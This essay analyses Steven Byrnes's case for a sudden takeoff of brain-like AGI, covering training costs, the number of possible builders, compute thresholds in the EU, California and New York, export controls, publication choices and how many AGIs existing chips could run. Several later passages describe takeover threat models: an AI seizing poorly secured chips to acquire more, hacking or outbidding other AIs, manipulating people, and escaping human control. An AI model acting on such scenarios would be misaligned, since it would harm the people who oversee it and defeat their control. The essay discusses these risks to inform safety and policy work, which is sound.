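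His numbers are not quite consistent. At 100 times human speed, a thirty-year childhood takes over three months, and finishing in two weeks requires a factor of nearly 800. Ten H100s would take over nine months to do the $10^{23}$ operations implied by his upper limit for the brain. To finish in two weeks, he needs another twentyfold reduction in computation, or two hundred chips. This hardly affects his conclusion, because two hundred chips are easy to rent, but it shows how rough the estimate is.

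Enlarging the system might take longer than training it. The short paper "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017, and ChatGPT appeared more than five years later. Most of the work between them went into larger models, better data and training methods that made the models useful. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would skip the slow parts of this work because it needs neither a huge data centre nor a vast collection of text. However, it would also need a reward function. The brain's innate rewards may be elaborate, and if the reward function has to be equally elaborate, the builders could only tell whether they had it right by raising the system and seeing how it turned out.

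The whole interval could last only one or two years if the discovery comes as working code and the rewards are simple. If the discovery comes from brain tissue and the rewards are complicated, five or ten years would be unsurprising.

### The argument for a sudden takeoff

Byrnes's boldest claim is that getting from an AI that is clearly relevant to AGI to superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. Thirty person-years is fifteen people working for two years. Byrnes says the same progress takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. AI systems do most of the research by the end of that scenario.

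In calendar time, he expects zero to two years. The time would be close to zero if a single training run passed both thresholds, perhaps in the same week.

Byrnes counts an AI as "clearly relevant" if many people see it as a path to AGI in the near future, if it is widely used for intellectual work, or if it produces impressive results of a kind nobody could get otherwise. LLMs passed this point long ago. His example of a field that hasn't is probabilistic programming, which has some enthusiasts, a few commercial uses and a few benchmark wins, but which most people ignore. He expects the algorithms that become superintelligence to be similarly obscure until very shortly before that happens.

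Byrnes bases his argument mainly on how LLMs and brain-like AGI learn. An LLM starts by imitating human text, but a brain-like AGI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in Go. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled player took a lot of invention, but making it far better than any human took little more than extra training. Byrnes thinks that anything that could stop a brain-like AI short of superintelligence would already have stopped it from doing useful work with language.

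The owners of a system that had reached human level would also have easy ways to improve it. They could give it more neurons, run it faster, make it more curious and less interested in status, or copy it and merge what the copies learn. At 100 times human speed, it could do the equivalent of three months' study of an unfamiliar subject in a day. If the builders got stuck, they could consult what Byrnes calls a "neuroscience overhang" of about 100,000 papers on details of the brain. Most are useless to an AI developer today, but he thinks they would quickly become useful to someone who knew roughly what the details were for.

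None of this requires an AI that improves itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), wrote the speed of takeoff as a fraction:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}.$$

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. People who expect LLMs to take off quickly usually think that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that automated researchers will increase effort even faster. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low once people have the right algorithm, so ordinary effort would be enough for a fast takeoff. Self-improvement would only shorten the end of an already short period. He argues that by the time an AI is excellent at AI research, it is excellent at everything else.

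Byrnes's claim about the threshold is partly true by definition. He says a new kind of AI will struggle for attention until it can do things LLMs can't. That threshold rises as LLMs improve. In 2020 a program that could write a decent essay would have impressed most people, but a brain-like AI that appeared now would have to do better than systems that can finish a week's programming. Takeoff therefore starts closer to its end point and gets shorter, even though the new algorithm is no easier to improve. The lack of warning would still be real, though, and that is Byrnes's main concern.

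### The case for a slower one

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, is the best-known critic of sudden takeoff. In Byrnes's summary, Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, so everybody would notice.

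Christiano argues that developers don't save easy improvements for later. If speed, size and copying are so powerful, developers will use them as soon as they can to make up for whatever a weaker AI lacks. A system that thinks half as well as a person but a hundred times as fast might already be worth selling. Developers would then use up these improvements while gradually bringing AI to human level, so they couldn't use them for a jump beyond it.

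Byrnes replies that for takeoff to be slow, at least one ingredient has to hold progress back for years, even while the AI is good enough to impress people. He can't see what that ingredient would be.

Christiano also argues that very profitable technologies rarely appear long after they first became possible, because someone would have found them earlier. Byrnes concedes that such cases are rare but gives some examples, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The first three are not much help, since no one was spending billions to find them. Nuclear energy is a better comparison, but it supports him only in part. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938, the first reactor ran in December 1942 and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. That is very fast by most standards, but the bomb still took more than six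 years and the labour of over 100,000 people after fission was discovered.

Ryan Greenblatt has given the most detailed reply, in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, where he suggests that the slow step could be making a new algorithm efficient. The first version is usually inefficient. It might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime to match top experts, though it would already beat them at some tasks. Developers would then need time to make it as efficient as a brain. If one childhood takes $10^{24}$ operations, as estimated earlier, this first version would take $10^{27}$, about twice as many as training Grok 4, and would cost $1.4 billion. Only a large company could afford that, and it would have a valuable product years before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

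He also thinks a short algorithm can take a long time to get right. Researchers needed many years to develop the core of a modern LLM, even though a 30-page guide could explain it.

Greenblatt then turns to AlphaZero. He estimates that ten times as much computation moved it up by about 2 to 4 standard deviations on the scale of human Go players. Part of the evidence is a training run of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, which went from roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human to somewhat above the best between its 15th and 40th hours. Going from a skilled player, 2 standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman one at 7.5 is a gain of 5.5. If each tenfold increase gives a gain of $s$, the computation has to grow by a factor of

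$$10^{5.5/s}.$$

That is 24 for $s = 4$ and about 560 for $s = 2$, which Greenblatt rounds to a range of 30 to 300. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top humans. At that rate, the same climb would take a factor of nearly 40,000.

How hard it would be to scale up training 300 times depends on how much computation the first version uses. If the first human-level system trained on ten H100s, its owners would need 3,000 to do 300 times as much training in the same time, and renting those for a month would cost about $4 million. If it needed 100,000 chips, they would need 30 million, which would take more than four years to get at a growth rate of four times a year. So the AlphaZero comparison fits a sudden takeoff if Byrnes is right about hardware and a gradual one if he isn't.

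The two also disagreed about what AlphaZero should stand for. Greenblatt pointed out that Go programs had spent many years getting from beginner to strong amateur by other methods. Byrnes suggested that LLMs correspond to those older programs and the new kind of AI to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt answered that, in that case, LLMs should be able to do a substantial share of human work before the new method arrives, and the new method should then need a year or two and vast computing resources to beat the best humans. That takeoff would be quite sudden, but it would not start in an unprepared world with only a handful of people involved. He guesses that takeoff would take between six months and a few years, with some chance of about a decade.

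### Understanding the algorithm piece by piece

A sudden takeoff would be more plausible if neuroscientists were likely to discover the brain's whole learning algorithm at once. One commenter, a longtime member of a laboratory that builds detailed models of the cortex, instead expected a lot of experimentation, and hoped that the systems would learn badly for a while before they learned well. Discoveries so far have been piecemeal, which fits this expectation. Neuroscientists have had a learning rule for the striatum since the 1990s, one for place cells since 2017, and at least two for different branches of a cortical neuron since 2025.

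Another commenter argued that AI would improve gradually, because natural selection works by small steps that each have to be useful. The brain's algorithm must therefore be a collection of separately useful inventions, which developers could adopt one at a time. But people may not rediscover the parts in the order they evolved. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have a machine that does nothing until the last piece is in, even though cruder engines worked at every stage of its history.

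Byrnes agrees that understanding will come piece by piece, and says it has done so for decades. But he claims that until almost all the pieces are in place, anything built from them will do only what LLMs can do more cheaply. He also doubts that developers could improve LLMs by adding single parts of the brain. Developers already use several of the brain's kinds of learning, including temporal-difference learning, and he thinks the part they lack is the cortex.

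Greenblatt thinks developers could still combine the new algorithm with imitation of human text, which would make early versions more useful and takeoff smoother. Byrnes objects that a person who automatically repeated whatever she heard others say would learn less. This objection seems too strong, because the imitation wouldn't have to be permanent. AlphaGo, which first learned from human games, beat the world's best players before AlphaZero did better without using human games. Developers who want results early will accept an awkward combination that works. For the same reason, they will probably use a partial understanding of the cortex in products before anyone has the complete algorithm.

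### What the history of LLMs suggests

Greenblatt's slow ingredient exists only if a new kind of AI starts out very inefficient and takes years to improve. LLMs are the obvious case to check, and Byrnes did so in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), although he says he has no experience training them.

The usual estimates of gains in AI efficiency seem to count against a sudden jump to superhuman AI. One estimate is that efficiency improved by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. If a brain-like AI had that much room for improvement, and each step took real work, it could take a decade to go from impressive to superhuman.

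Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small models with and without the main inventions of the period, and found that these inventions accounted for less than a factor of 10. Other inventions they surveyed accounted for less than another factor of 10. Multiplied together, these come to less than 100, which leaves a factor of more than 220 unexplained.

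Byrnes, following this study, attributes much of the rest to how people measure progress. Suppose the transformer was $N$ times as efficient as the older design at the scale of 2018 and $10N$ times as efficient at the scale of 2025. A company that adopted it in 2018 and then only bought more chips would seem to have made its algorithms ten times better without changing them. He concludes that, apart from the transformer, better learning algorithms have improved training by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year.

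His check is nanochat, a small LLM that costs $73 to train and matches GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that cost about $43,000. The cost fell by a factor of about 600. Byrnes suggests one way to divide it up:

$$\underbrace{6}_{\text{cheaper hardware}} \times \underbrace{5}_{\text{learning algorithm}} \times \underbrace{2.5}_{\text{tuning to the hardware}} \times \underbrace{8}_{\text{better data}} = 600.$$

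The split is a guess, and others would also fit the total. If it is roughly right, the learning algorithm accounts for a small part of the improvement. A brain-like AGI would depend much less on a large collection of good text, so Byrnes expects the gains from better data to be mostly irrelevant to it. It should also need so little computation that researchers could test new ideas quickly.

Byrnes takes the history as support for the view that machine learning researchers who attempt a task soon get close to the most efficient method their data and hardware allow. He associates this view with Christiano, who guessed in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given 2017's computers and data but none of its AI, could nearly catch up with the state of the art in three years. That is 60 person-years, not far from Byrnes's 30. The two disagree mainly about whether a major unexpected discovery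 remains to be made.

Several people think Byrnes's factor of 10 is too low. One commenter listed more than a dozen inventions that the study had not tested, one of which, a training method called Muon, might be worth a factor of 2 alone. One of the researchers replied that these inventions came after the period the study covered. Another commenter pointed out that inventions may help large models more than the small ones in the experiments. A third objected to leaving out reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which let LLMs do things that older models could not do however much compute they used. Byrnes doesn't deny that this mattered, but he puts it in a separate category because it is hard to express as efficiency.

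Other measurements show much faster progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds that the computation needed to reach an already achieved level of ability falls by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on the method. It forecasts a factor of about 20 over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. These figures include gains from better data as well as better learning rules, because "algorithmic progress" covers both, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains.

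For Greenblatt's hypothetical system, which starts out 1,000 times less efficient than a brain, the rates lead to very different takeoffs:

| Improvement in efficiency per year | Where the rate comes from | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Byrnes's estimate for LLM learning algorithms | 26 |
| 3 times | The retrospective on Cotra's forecast | 6 |
| 20 times | MIRI's expectation for the next year | 2.3 |

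Byrnes's own figure implies the slowest takeoff, if the gap exists. He would answer that progress has been slow because there was little left to gain, so a new algorithm would never be 1,000 times worse than it could be. But the transformer of 2018 built on decades of work on neural networks, and the first program to learn like a cortex might be closer to the neural networks of 1990. Byrnes himself says the comparison with LLMs is not very strong evidence, partly for this reason.

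The dependence on scale is another difficulty for him. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* observes that many past improvements helped more when developers used more computation, which could be used to argue either for or against an explosion in AI software. If the same is true of a brain-like AI, experiments on a few chips would miss some of the best improvements, and the group with the largest computers would get ahead.

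### How much the world would notice first

Byrnes expects superintelligence to appear in a world much like today's, perhaps before its developers have finished testing. He thinks engineers would do better to work on the next version than to prepare the current one for customers. A project with low computing costs would also have little need for revenue.

Flourish would be a counterexample if it followed its plan to offer its continually learning model well before its hoped-for breakthrough. Companies with investors have to show progress, and a model that learns from its user would be useful long before it was a superintelligence. If it sold well, competitors and governments would have some warning, though they might not recognise it, since a phone that slowly gets better at helping its owner is not obviously a step towards AGI.

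A takeoff of one to five years after the first impressive results seems more likely than one of a few weeks, mainly because first versions tend to be inefficient and their makers tend to sell them. A much faster takeoff is still too likely to ignore, especially if the algorithm turns out to run on a few chips. The developers could also choose to go slowly, but Byrnes thinks that would gain months at best, and only if one group were far ahead and nobody else knew how its system worked.

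## Who could build it, and how fast it would spread

Only about a dozen companies can currently afford to train the most capable AI systems. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates that tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford to train brain-like AGI once the method is known. He doesn't show how he got this number, which depends mainly on what a training run costs.

### Three training budgets

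In the cheapest case, the builder needs one gaming card. More than a million people probably own a card as fast as the RTX 4090, so hardware would hardly limit who could build it. But training on one 4090 would take over seven years if, as Byrnes expects, it requires a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, or $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. He thinks researchers would really use ten H100s, which could finish in about two months and would cost about $28,000 to rent.

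At that price, skill limits who could build it. NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, received over 21,000 papers in 2025, and many of the groups that wrote them could probably reproduce a published method. "Tens of thousands" is therefore a reasonable guess, though perhaps a little high.

In the middle case, a childhood at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s costs about $1.4 million. Few hobbyists could pay that, but a start-up, a hedge fund, a large university department or a criminal gang could. Stanford's AI Index counted about 2,000 newly funded AI companies in 2024 alone, so there would still be thousands of possible builders.

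Greenblatt thinks the first version might be 1,000 times less efficient than a brain. In that case, the most expensive one, it would cost $1.4 billion. Perhaps ten or twenty companies could pay for it, along with some governments.

| Training run | FLOP | Cost | Possible builders (rough guess) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's estimate, on ten H100s | $2 \times 10^{22}$ | $28,000 | Tens of thousands |
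| One childhood at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s | $10^{24}$ | $1.4 million | Thousands |
| An inefficient first version | $10^{27}$ | $1.4 billion | Ten to twenty companies, some governments |

Even if human-level AI were expensive to build at first, it could become cheap over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes two effects of more efficient training. The access effect is that more people can afford a given ability as it gets cheaper. Developers can also get more ability from the same budget, which is called the performance effect.

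Suppose a company spends $1.4 billion training its first AGI, and a start-up can spend $1.4 million. If training efficiency triples every year, the start-up can match that AGI after about six years. By then, the company's $1.4 billion buys about a thousand times as much training as it did before. Small groups eventually get each ability, but usually after large ones have moved on to more capable systems.

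This would give governments some warning, since the first dangerous system would come from a company they already know about. But this assumes the large companies are working on the right method. If a small group finds the algorithm and it needs only ten chips from the start, the large companies' data centres won't put them ahead, although they could catch up quickly if the group published.

LLM developers also have an advantage in data, and a brain-like AGI would remove most of that advantage. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) describes the same two effects for data. Suppose a program that reads scans for a rare disease has an error rate of $1/\sqrt{d}$ after $d$ examples, and doctors will accept a rate of up to 2%. A hospital with 500 scans gets 4.5%, which is too high. If a better algorithm learns as much from one scan as the old one did from ten,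 the rate falls to 1.4% and the hospital can use the program. The better algorithm also lowers the rate for a hospital chain with 50,000 scans, from 0.45% to 0.14%, but the chain already had a usable program.

### What could narrow the field

A published method can still be hard to use. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded using only published papers. They all needed contact with people who had built one and knew things they had never thought to write down.

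Software spreads more easily, because working code contains many details that a paper leaves out. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained its R1 model to reason by trial and error. Within days, a group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect for about $30 in a small model that solved number puzzles. Their model was far weaker than R1, but the method had clearly spread. So unwritten knowledge might protect a first builder for months if the builder published only a description, and for much less time if it published code.

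A large company that missed the discovery could hire the people who made it, which could also leave fewer groups able to build the AI. Few people know both machine learning and the relevant neuroscience, and in 2025 Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers pay packages worth over $100 million.

A builder also has to give the system experiences to learn from, as a child has. Books and videos are easy to get, but a simulated world needs people in it who react sensibly. Existing LLMs could play those people fairly well and fairly cheaply, so the need for such experiences probably wouldn't stop a competent group.

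The need to design a reward function might not stop anyone either. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes predicts that developers will try obvious reward functions, switch the system off when it misbehaves, and try again. He expects this to produce impressive and profitable systems as long as they are too weak to escape human control. A careless group would therefore see encouraging results before it ran into serious trouble.

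The number of builders matters mainly because each one could make a catastrophic mistake. If each has a 1% chance of making one, the chance that at least one of ten does so is about 10%, and with 1,000 builders it is nearly 100%. These figures assume that the chances are independent. In reality they would not be, since builders would copy one another's precautions and errors, but more builders would still mean more risk.

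But if takeoff were fast, and the first group got from a promising system to superintelligence in a few weeks, the others would have no time to make their own mistakes. Byrnes thinks the first such AI would have a large advantage, because it could take over some chips and use them to try to take over more. The tens of thousands of other possible builders would then matter only because any of them might have been first, so it would be hard for a government to know whom to watch.

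### What laws and chip controls would cover

Several laws use training computation to decide which AI models need closer oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set the threshold at $10^{26}$ FLOP. Most duties in the two state laws apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

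A training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the threshold in the two American state laws, so a start-up that trained an AGI this way would not have to publish a safety plan under either state law.

The EU could still regulate it to some extent. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model that can produce language generally counts as general-purpose above $10^{23}$ FLOP, so the start-up would have to provide technical documentation and a summary of its training data. The Commission can also decide that a model below $10^{25}$ FLOP poses systemic risk because of what it can do or how many people use it. But the Act exempts research and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market, and Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive at that stage.

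A successful AGI might cross the thresholds later, because it would keep learning. Suppose its owner puts 1,000 copies to work in separate jobs, each running at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, and merges what they learn into one model. If all of that counts as training, the model would pass the European threshold after nearly four months and the American ones after about three years.

Legislators could lower the thresholds, and California's technology department must review its definitions every year from 2027. But a threshold low enough to cover a $28,000 run would also cover many ordinary AI models, and officials would have trouble finding the dangerous one among them.

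Export controls have a similar problem with small runs. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and since 2023 the restrictions have covered even the RTX 4090. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, and the middle case needs only 1,000. *AI in 2025*, a conference summary from the research non-profit FAR.AI, mentions a bill from Congressman Bill Foster that would require chips to verify their location. This could expose a warehouse of smuggled chips, but it wouldn't stop someone from using ten chips they bought legally.

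Small runs are also hard to see from outside. With cooling, ten H100s use about 14 kilowatts, roughly as much as five electric ovens. A thousand use about 1.4 megawatts, which is normal for a large office building. A cluster of 100,000 uses 140 megawatts, so its owner can hardly hide the buildings and power lines.

Byrnes thinks governments would gain only a little from knowing where all the giant data centres are and what code they run. He is right about the training stage if his estimate of its cost is correct. He is too pessimistic about what comes afterwards, because a million copies of an AGI are hard to hide, unlike a single one on ten chips. Monitoring could show that somebody had started running AGIs in large numbers, and export controls could limit how many a country could run.

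### Whether to publish the algorithm

If a builder needs so few chips, the algorithm is the only thing that is scarce, and the people looking for it disagree about whether to share it. Astera has promised that its neuroscience programme will release results, data, code and methods as it produces them, because the work is "too consequential to lock behind closed doors". The programme will also work closely with Astera's AI team, which can test theories about the brain by building them into software. Astera hopes other researchers will build on its ideas. It also expects medical benefits, and estimates that brain disorders in the US cost over $1.5 trillion a year.

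Byrnes, whom Astera has funded since August 2022, would stop research on the cortex's algorithm if he had a magic wand, at least until safety work catches up. But he opposes sabotaging it, because that would do harm and attract the wrong people to AI safety. He also thinks a legal ban is too unlikely to be worth discussing, since governments would have to regulate people who experiment with small models and post the results online.

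Byrnes mentions American controls on encryption as a precedent. In the early 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Programmers spread it anyway, and one publisher printed the source code as a book, which people abroad could legally buy and scan. In 1999 a panel of federal judges ruled that the controls violated free speech, but the full court withdrew the ruling for a rehearing, and the government then relaxed the rules itself. Byrnes exaggerates slightly when he says the courts struck the controls down, but the controls did fail to keep the algorithm in the country.

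Byrnes also worries that campaigns against AI help researchers who are trying to replace LLMs. The campaigns mostly attack LLMs, so these researchers can agree with the campaigners and present their own methods as safer. He says nearly everyone he can think of who does this kind of research already describes it with words such as "controllability" or "robustness". He believes most of them are sincere but mistaken.

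Byrnes acknowledges that secrecy has drawbacks too. If the method gets out, takeoff becomes even faster and nobody has time to prepare. If it stays secret, the public can't evaluate the risks, most safety researchers can't study the system, and society can't adapt to it. A secretive builder would also hold enormous power with nobody to check its work.

Secrecy at Astera could also achieve nothing, because others are looking for the algorithm too. Flourish has named founders with links to Johns Hopkins University, according to Hoodline (2026), and Jeff Bezos increased his initial $50 million stake as the company raised more money. Its investors will probably want it to keep such a discovery secret, at least until it has a product. If Astera withheld its results, Flourish would be more likely to find the algorithm first and be the only one to have it. Withholding them would still help if Flourish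 needed those results to find it.

As a compromise, Byrnes wants neuroscientists to work out the innate reward circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem first, and the cortex's learning algorithm much later. Someone who then built a brain-like AGI would at least know how human compassion works. Currently, most neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and look at the brainstem mainly where it sends signals to those regions. Byrnes also wants work on reward functions published before developers need it, since they will probably search for something they can use once their own attempts start to go wrong.

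*Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, by Marblestone and Payne, proposes something similar as government policy. They point out that existing brain maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. They also think training an LLM on people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings changes its behaviour but may leave its internal drives untouched.

Brain mapping suits this plan because a connectome of the cortex mostly shows what an animal has learned, while a connectome of the hypothalamus would show innate circuits. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* allows that connectomics might do more good than harm, as long as researchers don't try to work out the brain's learning algorithm.

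The plan has two weaknesses. The essay in Asterisk argues that reward signals are what AI developers can still learn from the brain. If that is right, a map of the innate reward circuits would speed up AI as well as make it safer, and Byrnes's preferred order could make AGI arrive sooner. The second weakness is that researchers may not be able to publish what they learn about compassion while withholding what they learn about curiosity, because the same circuits could be involved in both.

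The other weakness is that mapping could take too long. A human hypothalamus is about 4 cubic centimetres, 4,000 times the volume of the piece of mouse cortex that took most of a decade to map. A mouse's is much smaller, but Byrnes suspects that human social drives differ in important ways even from a chimpanzee's. An engineer who worked on the fruit-fly connectome told him in 2023 that a whole mouse brain might take about ten years, if all went well, and a primate brain a few decades. Mapping will get faster, but researchers could easily work out the cortex's algorithm first. The proposal is still worth funding, because even a partial map would help safety researchers.

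### One learner for every job

Byrnes thinks AGI won't have to be adapted to each industry. Economists usually expect companies to spend years adapting a new technology this way, and many people who work on LLMs think AI will do the adapting itself. Byrnes's view rests on a comparison with people. Eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and when one of them wants to become an industrial designer, they learn how. He expects the same of AGI, with one design for every occupation and every robot.

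This follows fairly directly from the definition of AGI, but learning a job is only part of getting to do it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the best-known case for a slow spread in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and people adopting those products, and they expect adoption to take decades. One of their examples is the electric motor. In 1900, nearly twenty years after the first power stations opened, motors supplied under 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not supply half until about 1920. Early factories had one big steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, and owners gained little by replacing it with one big motor. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor and changing the factory's layout, which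 meant building new factories and retraining workers.

Byrnes answers this example well by pointing out that an AGI, unlike a motor, could redesign a factory. It could also start a new company with no old habits to change, and established companies would then have to adapt quickly or lose their customers.

His comparison of AGIs with skilled immigrants works less well for regulated jobs. Even a very good surgeon who moves to the US usually has to repeat years of hospital training before she can practise. Legislators could impose similar rules on AGIs, and the professions that would lose income would have a strong incentive to ask for them.

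Regulation and liability could also slow its spread. Regulators prefer to test a medical device once and approve that version. An AGI that learns at work would change slightly every day, and after a year two copies in different hospitals might diagnose the same patient differently. Hospitals accept such differences between human doctors, but each doctor has her own licence and insurance. Someone would have to decide who pays when an AGI makes a mistake, and insurers would want a few years of records before setting a price.

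Physical equipment is another limit. Fewer than 5 million industrial robots operate in factories worldwide. Byrnes expects robots to be a small problem, because remote-controlled ones are already cheap and capable and lack only a good operator. He may be right about their design, but somebody still has to make them. The car industry produces about 90 million vehicles a year, so manufacturers could probably build robots in similar numbers after several years of converting factories and suppliers.

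The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu argue that extra intelligence eventually stops helping much if physical work doesn't keep up. A simple calculation illustrates this. If a fraction $p$ of a project's time is physical, and thinking gets $s$ times faster, the whole project gets faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{p + (1-p)/s}.$$

Suppose a drug project spends half its time on trials in patients and the rest on thinking. Making the thinking 100 times faster would make the whole project about twice as fast. If trials took up only a tenth of the original time, the project would be about nine times as fast.

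Byrnes argued with Kording about this at length online but, according to *My AGI safety research*, doesn't seem to have changed Kording's mind. The formula favours Kording by treating $p$ as fixed, when better thinking can also reduce the physical work, for example by choosing drugs more likely to succeed, so fewer trials fail. But trials still have to wait for patients to get better or worse.

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed the disagreement in a joint article with several people behind *AI 2027*. Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until a strong form of AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon and people put it to use. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow adoption therefore applies mainly to current AI and its near successors, and much less to the system Byrnes describes.

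Brain-like AGI would probably spread much faster in some jobs than in others. In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs, or about 60 million, entirely from home. Companies could give many of those jobs to an AGI within a year or two, since the work needs no robot and often no licence. Nursing, plumbing and surgery could take a decade or more.

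### How many workers the existing chips could run

The number of chips also limits how fast AGI could spread. Epoch AI estimated around the start of 2026 that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of over 15 million H100s, and that the total was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would now be equivalent to about 40 million H100s.

As before, an H100 does about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second. If a human-level worker needs $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, each chip can run four, and all the chips together can run

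$$40 \text{ million} \times 4 = 160 \text{ million workers}.$$

If each AGI needs $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, the number falls to 16 million. Byrnes expects there to be enough chips for hundreds of millions of AGIs when the method arrives. His estimate is consistent with the lower compute requirement, given a few more months of chip production.

Limited memory could reduce these numbers a lot. AGIs that each learn from their own experience can't share all their weights, so each needs some memory of its own, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes.

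| What each worker needs | H100s per worker | Workers at once |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{14}$ FLOP/s | 0.25 | 160 million |
| $10^{14}$ FLOP/s and 100 gigabytes of its own | 1.25 | 32 million |
| $10^{15}$ FLOP/s | 2.5 | 16 million |
| $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, fetching one byte per operation | 30 | 1.3 million |

An AGI doesn't sleep, so it could work 168 hours a week compared with a person's 40. At that rate, 160 million AGIs would do the work of about 670 million full-time workers, and 16 million would do the work of about 67 million. The world has about 3.6 billion workers. Even at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, the existing chips could in principle cover every US job that people can do from home, but only if their owners stopped using them for anything else.

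### Who would hold the power

At $2 per chip-hour, an AGI that needs $10^{14}$ FLOP/s costs 50 cents an hour to run, and one that needs $10^{15}$ costs $5. If each does work worth $50 an hour, a chip earns

$$\frac{4 \times \$50}{\$2} = 100$$

times its rent in the first case and 10 times in the second. A group with ten H100s and 40 AGIs could earn $2,000 an hour, which would rent another 1,000 chips. Those would run 4,000 AGIs and earn enough to rent 100,000 chips.

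In theory, a tiny group could grow to the size of a leading AI company in two steps, but it would have to find customers for 4,000 new workers and then for 400,000. Once other people understood what was happening, they would bid for chips too, and rents would rise until most of the profit went to the chips' owners.

A few large companies own most of the data centres' computing power. Gaming PCs would not change this much, even if an AGI needed only $10^{14}$ FLOP/s. Nvidia has claimed an installed base of over 100 million RTX cards, but most are several times slower than a 4090. At about $1.5 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP/s each, they could run at most 15 million AGIs, about a tenth of what the data centres could run. If an AGI needed $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, running one would take nearly 70 of these cards working together.

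Countries would also differ in how many AGIs they could run. In a 2025 survey of large AI clusters, Epoch AI found that about 75% of the computing power was in the US and 15% was in China. If all AI chips are split the same way, the US could run about 120 million AGIs at the lower requirement and China 24 million. At the higher requirement, they could run 12 million and 2.4 million. Export controls would therefore affect the balance of power even if they couldn't stop anyone from building the first AGI.

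Power would be fairly concentrated whether running an AGI took $10^{14}$ or $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, even with thousands of possible builders. At $10^{14}$, small groups and individuals could own a few AGIs, which would help them compete but also help criminals. At $10^{15}$, nearly everyone would have to rent from a data centre, whose owner could refuse dangerous customers or overcharge everybody. Power would be most concentrated if the first version cost $1.4 billion to train, because the same few companies would own both the AGI and the chips.

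This assumes that the chips stay under their owners' control, which Byrnes doubts. He uses the term "free energy" for untaken opportunities, such as poorly secured chips, cheap rents and people who are easy to manipulate. Christiano hopes that a gradual spread of well-behaved AIs would use these up before a dangerous one arrived. Byrnes replies that a later and much smarter AI would find opportunities its predecessors had missed. In his view, five years of mediocre AGIs would not help if a superintelligence could then outbid or hack all of them. Nor does he think a stage of genius-level AGIs in between would help, because one of the jumps would still be too big.

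This is convincing if each jump is large and sudden. If AI improves in many small steps over several years, each generation can secure the computers that the next might attack, and no single AI gets far ahead. Byrnes thinks such gradual progress is implausible.

Byrnes's biggest worry about giving an AGI human social instincts is that they may work well only in someone who lives at human speed among people of similar power. An AGI that thought 100 times faster than everyone else and controlled millions of chips would not be in that position. Limiting how many chips one AGI could control and better protecting data centres against break-ins would help keep an AGI in the conditions where those instincts may work well.
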